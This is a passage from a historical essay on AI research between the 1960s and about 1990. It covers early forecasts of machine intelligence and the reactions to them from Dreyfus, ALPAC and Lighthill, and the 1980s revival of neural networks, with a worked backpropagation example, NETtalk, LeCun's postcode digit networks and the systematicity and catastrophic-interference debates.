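Even on the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, one run would have cost at least two of the Office of Naval Research's typical grants, and researchers usually need many runs before one succeeds. At the price of a CDC 6600, a dollar bought about one operation a second, not the million that some online discussions assume for 1970 when they conclude that the cost was trivial. Special-purpose machines were not an easy way around this, since Liu notes that by the time Rosenblatt finished Tobermory, simulations on ordinary digital computers were faster.

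Slow computers cannot explain why nobody in the 1960s showed that hidden layers could be trained, because a small test of backpropagation would have taken little computing time. The method takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, so a network with 1,000 weights, about the size of the largest Madalines, would need 60 million operations to go through 10,000 examples. That is less than an hour and a half on the IBM 704 and about a minute on the CDC 6600. But the speed of computers does make it likely that backpropagation, if someone had found it, would have had little use outside the laboratory for years. Liu similarly doubts that researchers could have done much with it in the 1970s.

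### Symbolic AI's missing rival

In 1976 Newell and Simon set out the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical system that manipulates symbols, such as a suitably programmed computer, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Most of their evidence came from programs that solved problems and from studies of how people do so. They also cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how a person or a machine might act intelligently.

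A lack of rivals is good evidence only if people have looked hard for them. By 1976 few people had the money or encouragement to look, and Olazaran argues that the settling of the perceptron dispute had helped cause the lack of rivals.

Some researchers continued to work on neural networks, mostly outside AI, in psychology and the study of the brain. In the United States they included Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson, Leon Cooper and Jack Cowan. Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima worked in Japan, and Fukushima avoided the training problem in 1969 by designing a deep visual network by hand. Europe was relatively strong in the field, with Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Christoph von der Malsburg in Germany, and David Willshaw, Igor Aleksander and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain. The Lighthill report, published in Britain in 1973, covered computer models of the nervous system as fully as symbolic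 AI.

Much of this work concerned associative memory, which recalls a whole pattern from part of it or from a linked pattern. A version of Hebb's rule is enough for simple cases. Suppose a unit should output +1 for the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and −1 for (1, −1, 1, −1). Each weight is the sum, over the two patterns, of the input multiplied by the desired output, which gives weights of 0, 2, −2 and 0. The first pattern then produces a total of 4 and the second a total of −4, so the signs are correct. If the second value of the first pattern is missing, the total falls to 2, but its sign is still correct. The same weights store both memories, and losing one weight need not destroy either memory. But patterns that are too similar interfere with each other.

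In 1973 von der Malsburg addressed another weakness of Hebb's rule, its tendency to make units respond too readily. In his model of the visual cortex, the total strength of the connections reaching each cell stayed constant, so when some grew stronger, others weakened. After repeated exposure to bars at various angles, different cells came to respond to different angles without being given the correct answers. Researchers could make progress with this model and the simple associative memory in the 1970s partly because neither required working out how units in a hidden layer contributed to errors.

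Newell and Simon were therefore partly right. The network models of 1976 offered specific theories of memory and perception, but nothing comparable to the symbolic programs that proved theorems or played chess. David Marr, who had published theories of how networks in the brain might learn, came to think in the early 1970s that describing neurons was not enough, and that researchers first had to analyse the task a visual system performs. He moved to machine vision within symbolic AI.

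Researchers who stayed in the field often knew little of one another's work. In 1979 Anderson and Hinton organised a small meeting at La Jolla, California, to bring them together. Anderson recalled that people had been doing much the same thing without knowing it.

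## Early predictions of machine intelligence and the reaction to them, 1957 to 1973

Between 1957 and 1970, several leading researchers publicly predicted when machines would match human intelligence. Their forecasts are now better known than most of the research behind them, but people often repeat them without the conditions the researchers attached. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original texts and concluded that the early optimism was real, but that later writers had exaggerated some of the best-known examples.

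### The perceptron in the newspapers

The perceptron demonstration of July 1958 showed only that a simulated network could learn to tell left from right, but *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a computer that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence." According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, Rosenblatt himself claimed it would be possible to build conscious brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line.

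The Navy encouraged such reports. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) credited Rosenblatt with having "demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that recognises its surroundings without human training. It added that the simulated perceptron had shown every time that it could teach itself. But the perceptron he had simulated could not sort pictures without a trainer. In an article that summer, Rosenblatt gave a theorem that a different version, whose weights gradually decayed, would form meaningful classes unaided. He reported no results from simulating that version.

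I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, discussed the theorem in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) repeated a report that Rosenblatt had told a recent symposium that his new mathematics replaced his earlier work. According to the report, the new mathematics was also incorrect. Good's list of Rosenblatt's contributions began with choosing a good name and attracting publicity, which had helped to bring in a $100,000 grant. Good still thought that mathematicians should work on the subject.

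Rosenblatt predicted that perceptrons could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands, and that later systems might translate speech and write abstracts of scientific papers. He set no dates and warned readers not to expect practical applications in the immediate future. Neural networks now do all these things, but with more than one trained layer. He was too cautious in thinking that a translating perceptron might need an ordinary computer to help with grammar and syntax, since later networks learned both from examples.

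### Simon's ten years and twenty years

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, was their joint work. Simon announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. He gave no date for this, but made four forecasts for the next ten years:

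- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein write that the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, a leading figure in operations research. A chess player quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read about the program the chess forecast relied on, and laughed at the forecast because they knew "too much about chess". The player was right to laugh, since the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks predictions about AI.

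The theorem forecast had slightly more evidence behind it. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, admired a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Instead of drawing extra lines, the program compared the triangle with its own mirror image. The programmers had not expected such a neat proof, but Pappus of Alexandria had already found it in antiquity. Computers took much longer to prove something that mathematicians did not already know.

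In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." The next sentence, seldom quoted, is about the jobs people would keep. Simon expected humans to retain an advantage in handling rough and irregular surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact.

He reasoned from the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that an hour of machine time costs the same as an hour of human work, and that in an hour a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping as a person but only twice as much repair work. A firm with a limited number of machines should use them for bookkeeping and leave the repairs to people, even though the machines are better at both.

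Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it less clear that Simon was predicting anything like human-level machine intelligence. It does show that he was not predicting an economy without human workers. But it does not weaken his technical claim much, because comparative advantage explains why people would keep jobs that machines could do. Simon wrote that machines would be "technologically" capable of any human work by 1980, which was wrong, though his list of the work that people would keep has proved much more accurate.

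### Good's four dates

In his 1959 paper, Good guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. This assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Unlike Simon, who put his faith in programs alone, Good expected the brain to join an ordinary computer to partly random networks. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the networks would do the rest.

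Good also expected very little time to pass between having no very good machine and having many exceedingly good ones. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it could almost design a better one, and that designing better ones would set off an "explosion" of progress. He was wrong about when machines would become useful. Speech recognisers, translation programs and chess programs were useful for many years without being able to design their successors.

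By 1962 Good had settled on 1978 as the date for machine intelligence, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of them in human form. He therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby's intelligence would mostly be a matter of money. He was assuming that the time evolution took over each step is a good guide to how hard that step is for engineers. But programs could already play draughts, which lizards cannot, so engineers were clearly not producing abilities in the order that evolution had.

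Good expected machine intelligence to have no upper limit, but admitted that he might be wrong. If there was a limit, he wrote, people might have to settle for machines that searched huge stores of information, translated languages, and wrote music and poetry very quickly but without much inspiration. This is a fair description of the language models of the early 2020s.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) discusses how to build a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry," mainly because matching the brain's speed would probably require a very large number of parts working in parallel. Computers would probably become about a million times as fast as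 neurons, but the brain does far more at once than any computer of the time could. A teacher would train the machine much like a child, by rewarding and correcting it, and the network would learn the meanings of words mostly on its own.

The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that a machine costing perhaps twice as much would be ultraintelligent and could then design better machines.

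In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) predicted that machine intelligence would arrive in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. This was sixteen years later than the date he had forecast in 1962. He also proposed an association to deal with the dangers of such machines.

### Minsky's forecasts and the *Life* quotation

Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." The word "may" makes this hard to refute, but he was 33 then and died in 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967 he was firmer, saying he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In the table, a generation is 25 to 30 years.

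| Forecast | What the forecaster expected | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | An important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Music of aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed, though critics had no agreed test |
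| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Missed |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines that may surpass people in general intelligence | His lifetime | Did not happen by 2016 |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Missed |
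| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence substantially solved | About 1992 to 1997 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

The table leaves out the most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky. In a November 1970 *Life* article about the SRI robot Shakey, Brad Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being." Minsky reportedly added that the machine would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself.

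Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he again said the quotation was made up. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at SRI, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach had described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said nobody had shown it to him working, because the group was changing computers during his visit. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Turing "Ronald".

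However, Darrach wrote that he had checked the forecast with other researchers, some of whom called it wishful and said they would need 15 years. Minsky had also made bold predictions in print. He later said that in 1970 he had agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981. So Minsky may well have been more optimistic in 1970 than he remembered. But "three to eight years" is much sooner than anything he predicted in print, and the only evidence for it is an unreliable article, so it should not count as his forecast.

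### Programmed intelligence soon, learned intelligence late

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was more careful in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He cited a study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He proposed spending about five years developing close partnerships between people and computers, which would leave 15 years to use them, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". His plan was worth following either way, because people would benefit from working with computers in the meantime.

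In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that programs guided by heuristics were in their infancy and would make remarkable advances in the next ten or twenty years. He expected few "spectacular results" from models of the brain's networks over the same period, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He pointed out that simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons, compared with some ten billion in the brain by the estimates of the time, and that even with ten billion artificial neurons, nobody would know how to connect them.

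Shannon's forecast about networks was correct. The revival came just over two decades later, in the mid-1980s, though it came from a new training method rather than a discovery about nerve cells. He was also right that progress in pattern recognition and translation might depend on systems in which no single component had a simple, describable function. He thought this might require a new type of computer, but later researchers achieved the same effect by simulating networks on digital computers.

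In the early 1960s, it was therefore consistent to expect programmed intelligence soon and learned intelligence much later. Programs could already prove theorems, while networks still had trouble recognizing letters. Minsky leaned the same way. In a 1961 panel discussion, he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. That would mean the main thing missing was the right program.

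Good does not fit this division, because he expected machine intelligence to arrive soon and to come largely from networks. He and Simon were both wrong about the date, but Good was mostly right about the method. The general systems that eventually came closest to Simon's description were produced by learning. Predicting when a goal will be reached is a separate problem from predicting how, and early success with one method told people little about either.

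John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, was at the same panel and was not persuaded. He began by admitting he was no expert on computers. When McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false, he answered point by point. He responded to Minsky's bets that the 704 could one day outread people by saying, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

### The survey of 1972

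The famous forecasts came from a few people. Most early papers on AI give no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. A 1972 survey, which Donald Michie of Edinburgh University reported the following year, is a better guide to opinion. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field were asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level.

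| Answer | Share | Period | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Wrong, though perhaps not by much |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Right |

(The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.)

The first answer was clearly wrong, since the AI systems of 1992 were narrow. The second was closer. ChatGPT appeared a month before the end of 2022 and could discuss almost any subject, but it often failed at reasoning that most adults find easy. By late 2026, AI systems did many kinds of intellectual work better than most adults. Whether they have reached the adult human level depends on how much weight one gives to what they still do badly, including most physical work. The third answer is right in either case, but it was the safest, because it covered every date from 2023 onwards.

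Of the specialists surveyed, 59 per cent expected human-level machines too early. But only about a quarter expected them within 20 years, so Simon and Minsky's optimism was not typical of the field by 1972. The survey does not show how confident anyone was.

### Dreyfus and the limits of explicit rules

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published one of the first books against AI in 1961. He argued that machine intelligence was ruled out by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Muehlhauser objects that if human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, machines might be too. Taube also argued that because words in different languages do not match one to one, translation requires intuition, which he said computers cannot have. The mismatch is real, but translation programs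 can now handle it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a stronger case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He noticed that game-playing, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition had all shown quick success on simple cases, then very slow progress. He thought researchers were mistaken to treat the first successes as steps towards general intelligence, just as it would be a mistake to treat climbing a tree as useful progress towards the moon.

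He explained the pattern by pointing to things people do without following explicit rules. A good chess player notices that one side of the board looks weak before working out any moves, whereas a program has to count through the possibilities. People also separate what matters in a problem from what doesn't, recognise a face without checking a list of features, and use context to interpret ambiguous words.

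The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already given an example of the last of these. In "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box, "pen" must mean an enclosure, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary and a grammar are not enough to work this out. Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that a translation program would need an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge about the world, and that supplying this knowledge was out of the question.

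Researchers' best-known reply to Dreyfus, who had mocked the state of computer chess, was a 1967 game that he lost to Mac Hack, a program from MIT. Dreyfus answered that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never claimed that computers could not improve. Papert wrote a long rebuttal accusing him of a series of fallacies. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but he found the 1965 report largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He thought the few researchers who responded often misrepresented it.

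This seems a fair verdict on the programs that Dreyfus studied. But he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer following explicit rules, and the broader claim has failed. Neural networks running on digital computers recognise faces and understand words in context without anyone having written the rules. They have also learned, from enormous amounts of text, the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply. Even the narrower claim held up poorly in chess, where Deep Blue won largely by counting through possibilities, at up to 200 million positions a second.

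### The translation report

Government committees had more direct influence than Dreyfus did. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee on automatic language processing, chaired by Pierce. The committee reported in 1966 that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect." By machine translation it meant translation that was useful without a human editor. Edited machine output existed, but the committee found that it cost more than ordinary translation and saved no time. It also found no shortage of human translators, so the government had little reason to pay for a substitute.

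The committee recommended supporting both basic research on language and tools to help human translators. Its recommendation on basic research had less effect than the criticism. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook that the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

Critics replied that the committee had considered only the needs of American agencies, most of which wanted Russian translated into English, and had ignored readers who would accept a rough translation. Shannon had suggested in 1963 that existing programs might be good enough to convey a text's general idea. The US Air Force apparently agreed, since it kept using machine translation and installed a new system, Systran, in 1970.

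The report's forecast was sound, because "immediate prospect" means within a few years, and useful translation of general text took decades. Shannon and Good had thought that for really good translation, the machine would have to deal with meaning. The report became misleading only when people took it as evidence that machine translation would never work.

### Lighthill

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field. His report, published in 1973, divided it into three parts: advanced automation, such as industrial control and the recognition of printed characters; the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system; and work meant to connect the two, which included building robots. Lighthill thought that the first two were worthwhile but had progressed less than their supporters had promised, and that the third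 hardly connected them.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot has ten possible actions at every step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans. Methods that work in a toy world of a few blocks can therefore become useless in an ordinary room. Lighthill thought programs avoided this problem only when people gave them detailed knowledge of one subject, in which case the achievement was not general.

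The council published replies alongside the report, and Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on television. McCarthy objected that Lighthill had left out the field's central subject, the study of how to solve problems, whether or not it helped industry or explained the brain. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. He was right, and the 1959 report on Friedberg's program evolution describes one example of the trouble it caused, but researchers still had no solution.

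According to Russell and Norvig, the British government used Lighthill's report as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Expert systems, which relied on the kind of detailed knowledge Lighthill had described, became commercially useful around 1980, and Britain's Alvey programme then restored the funding. Nilsson counts the decade from about 1975 as boom years for AI as a whole.

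Lighthill's doubts about general methods held up for longer, since expert systems were narrow. His denial that there was a bridge between automation and the study of the mind has held up less well. In the 1980s, psychologists modeling the mind and engineers building systems to read handwriting began to train neural networks by the same method.

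## The return of neural networks and the second dispute, 1982 to 1995

The small community of network researchers grew in the early 1980s, partly because physicists joined it. In 1982 one of them, John Hopfield, analysed an associative memory in which every connection is equally strong in both directions. He assigned a number, called the energy, to each state of the network and showed that it never rises when units update their outputs one at a time. The network therefore settles at a low point of the energy, and a version of Hebb's rule can put the stored memories at these low points.

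Hopfield's network had no hidden units. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a biophysicist, added them in the Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off partly at random. Their training rule required the network to settle many times before each change to the weights, so learning was very slow. Backpropagation was much faster and did not need random units.

### One step of backpropagation

The method needs units whose output changes smoothly with their input. In the 1986 book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams mostly used the curve y = 1/(1 + e^(θ − s)), where y is the unit's output, s is the weighted sum of its inputs and θ is its threshold. The slope of this curve is y(1 − y), which is largest, at 0.25, when the unit is halfway between off and on.

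Each training step has four parts:

1. In the forward pass, the program sets the inputs and works out the output of each layer in turn.
2. It compares the final output, o, with the correct output, t, and calculates the error, ½(t − o)².
3. In the backward pass, it works out how much a small change in each weight would change the error.
4. It changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

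The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus. A weight in the last layer affects the output unit's sum, the sum affects the output, and the output affects the error. The chain rule multiplies these three effects together. The change to a weight that carries the signal h from a hidden unit is η × δ × h, where η is the step size and δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o) is the output unit's error signal.

A hidden unit affects the error only through the units it feeds. If it feeds a single output unit through a weight w, its error signal is h(1 − h) × w × δ, where h is the hidden unit's output, h(1 − h) is the slope of its response, and δ is the output unit's error signal. If it feeds several units, the program adds w × δ for all of them before multiplying by the slope. This calculation solves the credit assignment problem for hidden layers.

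Suppose a network with two hidden units has to learn exclusive-or. Each hidden unit is connected to the inputs A and B and to the output unit. The first hidden unit starts with weights of 0.4 from A and −0.3 from B, and the second with −0.2 from A and 0.6 from B. Their weights to the output unit are 0.5 and −0.4, and all thresholds are 0. The trainer turns on A alone, so the correct output is 1.

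The hidden units' sums are 0.4 and −0.2, which give outputs of 0.599 and 0.450. The output unit's sum is 0.5 × 0.599 − 0.4 × 0.450 = 0.119, and its output is 0.530. Its error signal is therefore 0.470 × 0.530 × 0.470 = 0.117. Passing this back gives the first hidden unit an error signal of 0.599 × 0.401 × 0.5 × 0.117 = 0.014, and the other 0.450 × 0.550 × (−0.4) × 0.117 = −0.012. One should have been more active and the other less, which a teacher who merely marked the answer wrong could not have shown. With a step size of 1, the changes are:

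| Adjustable value | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from A to hidden unit 1 | 0.4 | +0.014 | 0.414 |
| Weight from A to hidden unit 2 | −0.2 | −0.012 | −0.212 |
| Weight from hidden unit 1 to output | 0.5 | +0.070 | 0.570 |
| Weight from hidden unit 2 to output | −0.4 | +0.053 | −0.347 |
| Threshold of hidden unit 1 | 0 | −0.014 | −0.014 |
| Threshold of hidden unit 2 | 0 | +0.012 | 0.012 |
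| Threshold of output unit | 0 | −0.117 | −0.117 |

B's weights stay the same because B is off. When the trainer turns on A alone again, the output is 0.576, closer to 1 than before. But the update has also raised the output for A and B together, which should be 0, from 0.506 to 0.553. The trainer therefore has to keep returning to all four cases.

Backpropagation finds the best direction in which to adjust a network's weights with one forward pass and one backward pass, and the two passes take about the same amount of computation. Minsky's hill-climber, which tried each weight separately, would need about 10,000 forward passes to find that direction for a network with 10,000 weights.

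Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times. One run took 558 passes through the four cases. Only two runs failed, both at the same local minimum, a point where no small change reduces the error even though a lower error is possible. They also trained a network with four hidden units to compute parity on four inputs. The network learned to count the inputs that were off, a mirror image of the layered parity network that Minsky and Papert had designed by hand in the 1960s.

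### Why the method spread only after 1986

Several people had found the method earlier. Control engineers used similar calculations in the 1960s, the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published a general version in 1970, and Werbos described it in his Harvard thesis. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France came up with similar methods for neural networks at about the same time as Rumelhart's group. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached the group by word of mouth, but Rumelhart told Olazaran that he had not heard of Werbos until well after publishing.

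Hinton nearly rejected backpropagation too. According to an interview quoted by Liu, he first told Rumelhart that it could not work, citing Rosenblatt's argument about identical units, which does not apply if the starting weights are random. He then objected that the network would get stuck in local minima, and kept working on Boltzmann machines for several years. When he did try backpropagation, the weights looked so different from what he expected that he thought it had failed, until he saw that the error was zero.

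The 1986 publications gave a clear derivation and evidence that hidden units could learn useful features. They also reached researchers who already wanted such a method, an audience Werbos had lacked. Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of people working on neural networks grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in San Diego in 1987 had 1,500. At a conference in Utah in 1986, Widrow heard a speaker mention his work from 1963. Nobody there knew him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

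### Pronouncing English and reading postcodes

Learning exclusive-or was useful only as a test of the method. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) tried pronunciation, a task with thousands of regularities and exceptions. Their network, NETtalk, took in seven letters at a time and had to give the phoneme, or speech sound, for the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, with 18,629 adjustable values including thresholds.

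Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk on 1,024 words of informal speech by a child in first grade. At first the network used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, so it seemed to babble. After ten passes through the words it was understandable, and after 50 it gave 95 per cent of the phonemes correctly. On a further 439 words from the same child, without more training, it gave 78 per cent of the phonemes correctly, which is a good result for such a small sample of English. The share of whole words it pronounced correctly would be lower. If errors were independent, it would get every sound right in only about 29 per cent of five-phoneme words.

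Researchers compared NETtalk with DECtalk, a commercial program that used a dictionary and hand-written rules. DECtalk was more accurate, but people in the field remarked that it had taken about 15 years of research, while NETtalk had taken a summer. Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, replied that the part comparable to NETtalk had taken only three years. NETtalk demonstrations also used DECtalk's speech synthesiser to produce the sound. NETtalk was therefore good evidence that learning could save a great deal of programming, but it did not yet show that learning gave better results.

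Handwritten digits were a more practical test. LeCun, by then at Bell Laboratories, and his colleagues trained a network on 7,291 digits from postcodes on mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, and tested it on another 2,007. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* gives its success rate on the test digits as 95 per cent.

LeCun's group designed the network to avoid the Mark I's trouble with letters that changed position. Each feature detector took its input from a small patch of the image, and copies of it with identical weights covered all the other patches. A detector that learned to find a short vertical stroke could then find one anywhere. The network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate values to learn. Fukushima had used a similar arrangement in his visual networks, but did not train them by backpropagation.

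In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) attributed much of the network's ability to generalise to such constraints. This partly supports Minsky and Papert, who had argued that a machine needs a good deal of structure to learn anything substantial quickly. A second network, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), could reject doubtful digits. It made errors on only 1 per cent of the postcode digits when it rejected about 9 per cent. A post office can use such a machine because people can read the rejected digits.

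### Minsky and Papert's second warning

Rumelhart and his colleagues presented their results as an answer to Minsky and Papert, and wrote that backpropagation "leads to solutions in virtually every case." Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue. They objected that backpropagation was only one way to calculate a direction for hill-climbing, and that hill-climbing had always worked on easy problems but usually became impractical on large ones. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule for a single layer, it could also miss a solution that existed.

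Papert used the exclusive-or network as an example in his essay of the same year, available at The Daily Papert. The network had gone through the four cases 558 times, for a total of 2,232 trials, and Papert asked whether this was "smart or stupid". Each half of the task, such as answering yes when only A is on, is much easier to learn than the two together. He and Minsky had proved that combining two tasks can make them harder for perceptrons by an arbitrarily large factor, and he thought connectionists should have to show that their new networks did not have this problem. He feared that the theory might rest on "quicksand", because all the examples were small and nobody had shown that the method would work on larger ones.

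The parity experiments gave some support to this fear. Learning parity on four inputs took 45,200 trials, about twenty times as many as on two. But these were single runs on networks with different layouts, so they show little about how quickly the number would keep rising with more inputs.

Other results were more encouraging. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, found that a network learned exclusive-or in about 245 presentations with two hidden units but only about 120 with 32. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, reported that networks got stuck in poor local minima only when they had just enough connections for the task. Extra connections provided paths around the barriers that created these minima. In later, unpublished experiments, Sejnowski trained a network with an 11-letter window on 18,000 words, and it then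 got 92 per cent of the phonemes right in 2,000 new words.

Minsky and Papert were right that backpropagation offers no guarantee of finding a solution, as the two failures on exclusive-or show. But they gave too little weight to the evidence that larger networks were often easier to train. Networks with billions of weights now learn by the same basic method, so it does not generally scale poorly.

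Papert also doubted that faster computers explained the revival, because the famous demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease." He seems to have been right about NETtalk. If the training words averaged four letters, its 50 passes through them required about 23 billion arithmetic operations, which would have taken roughly six hours on a CDC 6600. TD-Gammon, only a few years later, would have needed months on the same machine.

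### Fodor and Pylyshyn on rearranging thoughts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. Symbolic theories explain it by treating a thought as a structure with parts, much like a sentence. A mind that can combine "John", "loves" and "Mary" into one of these thoughts has what it needs to form the other.

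Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why people who can think "John loves Mary" can always think "Mary loves John" too. A network can have a unit for the first thought and none for the second. A trainer could teach it both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that connectionism left the human ability as an accident of training. If connectionists answered by building symbol structures out of units, they would be describing the brain's hardware without changing the symbolic theory of thought.

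Turning on a unit for each part of a thought does not distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". If John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), adding them gives (1, 1) in both cases. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed multiplying the code for each person by a code for that person's role. The simplest case uses four units, for John as lover, John as loved, Mary as lover and Mary as loved. "John loves Mary" is then (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Mary loves John" is (0, 1, 1, 0). The same method works when each code is a pattern over many units.

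Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a network could represent both thoughts this way, but that nothing in the theory required it to. They were right, but symbolic theories have a similar gap. A programmer can write a grammar that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John", so symbols guarantee systematicity only if one also assumes that the rules apply generally.

Rumelhart and colleagues had trained a network on 100 of the 104 family relationships in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. It gave the right answers for the four it had not seen, because its hidden units had learned to represent generation and branch of the family in the same way for both trees. But this generalisation was narrower than the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn described, because the network had separate units for a person in the question and a person in the answer. Learning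 that Colin has an aunt called Jennifer did not in itself enable it to answer that Jennifer has a nephew called Colin.

### New learning that wiped out old

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated a weakness of neural networks by experiment. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit additions that include a 1, such as 1 + 9 and 9 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. Then, much as a school might, they trained it on the 17 that include a 2. The network learned the new sums but quickly lost the old ones. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first.

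Their other experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory, in which people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same first words but different partners. After learning the second list, people could still recall about half of the first, but the network's score on the first list fell to nearly zero. McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units and the step size, among other things, but this did not solve the problem, which they called catastrophic interference.

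The update in the exclusive-or example shows why this happens. It improved the answer for A alone but worsened the answer for A and B together, because both answers depend on the same weights. If the trainer never presents A and B together again, nothing corrects the second answer. Networks can usually learn both sets of sums if the trainer mixes them, so the limit comes from how they are trained, not from what they can represent.

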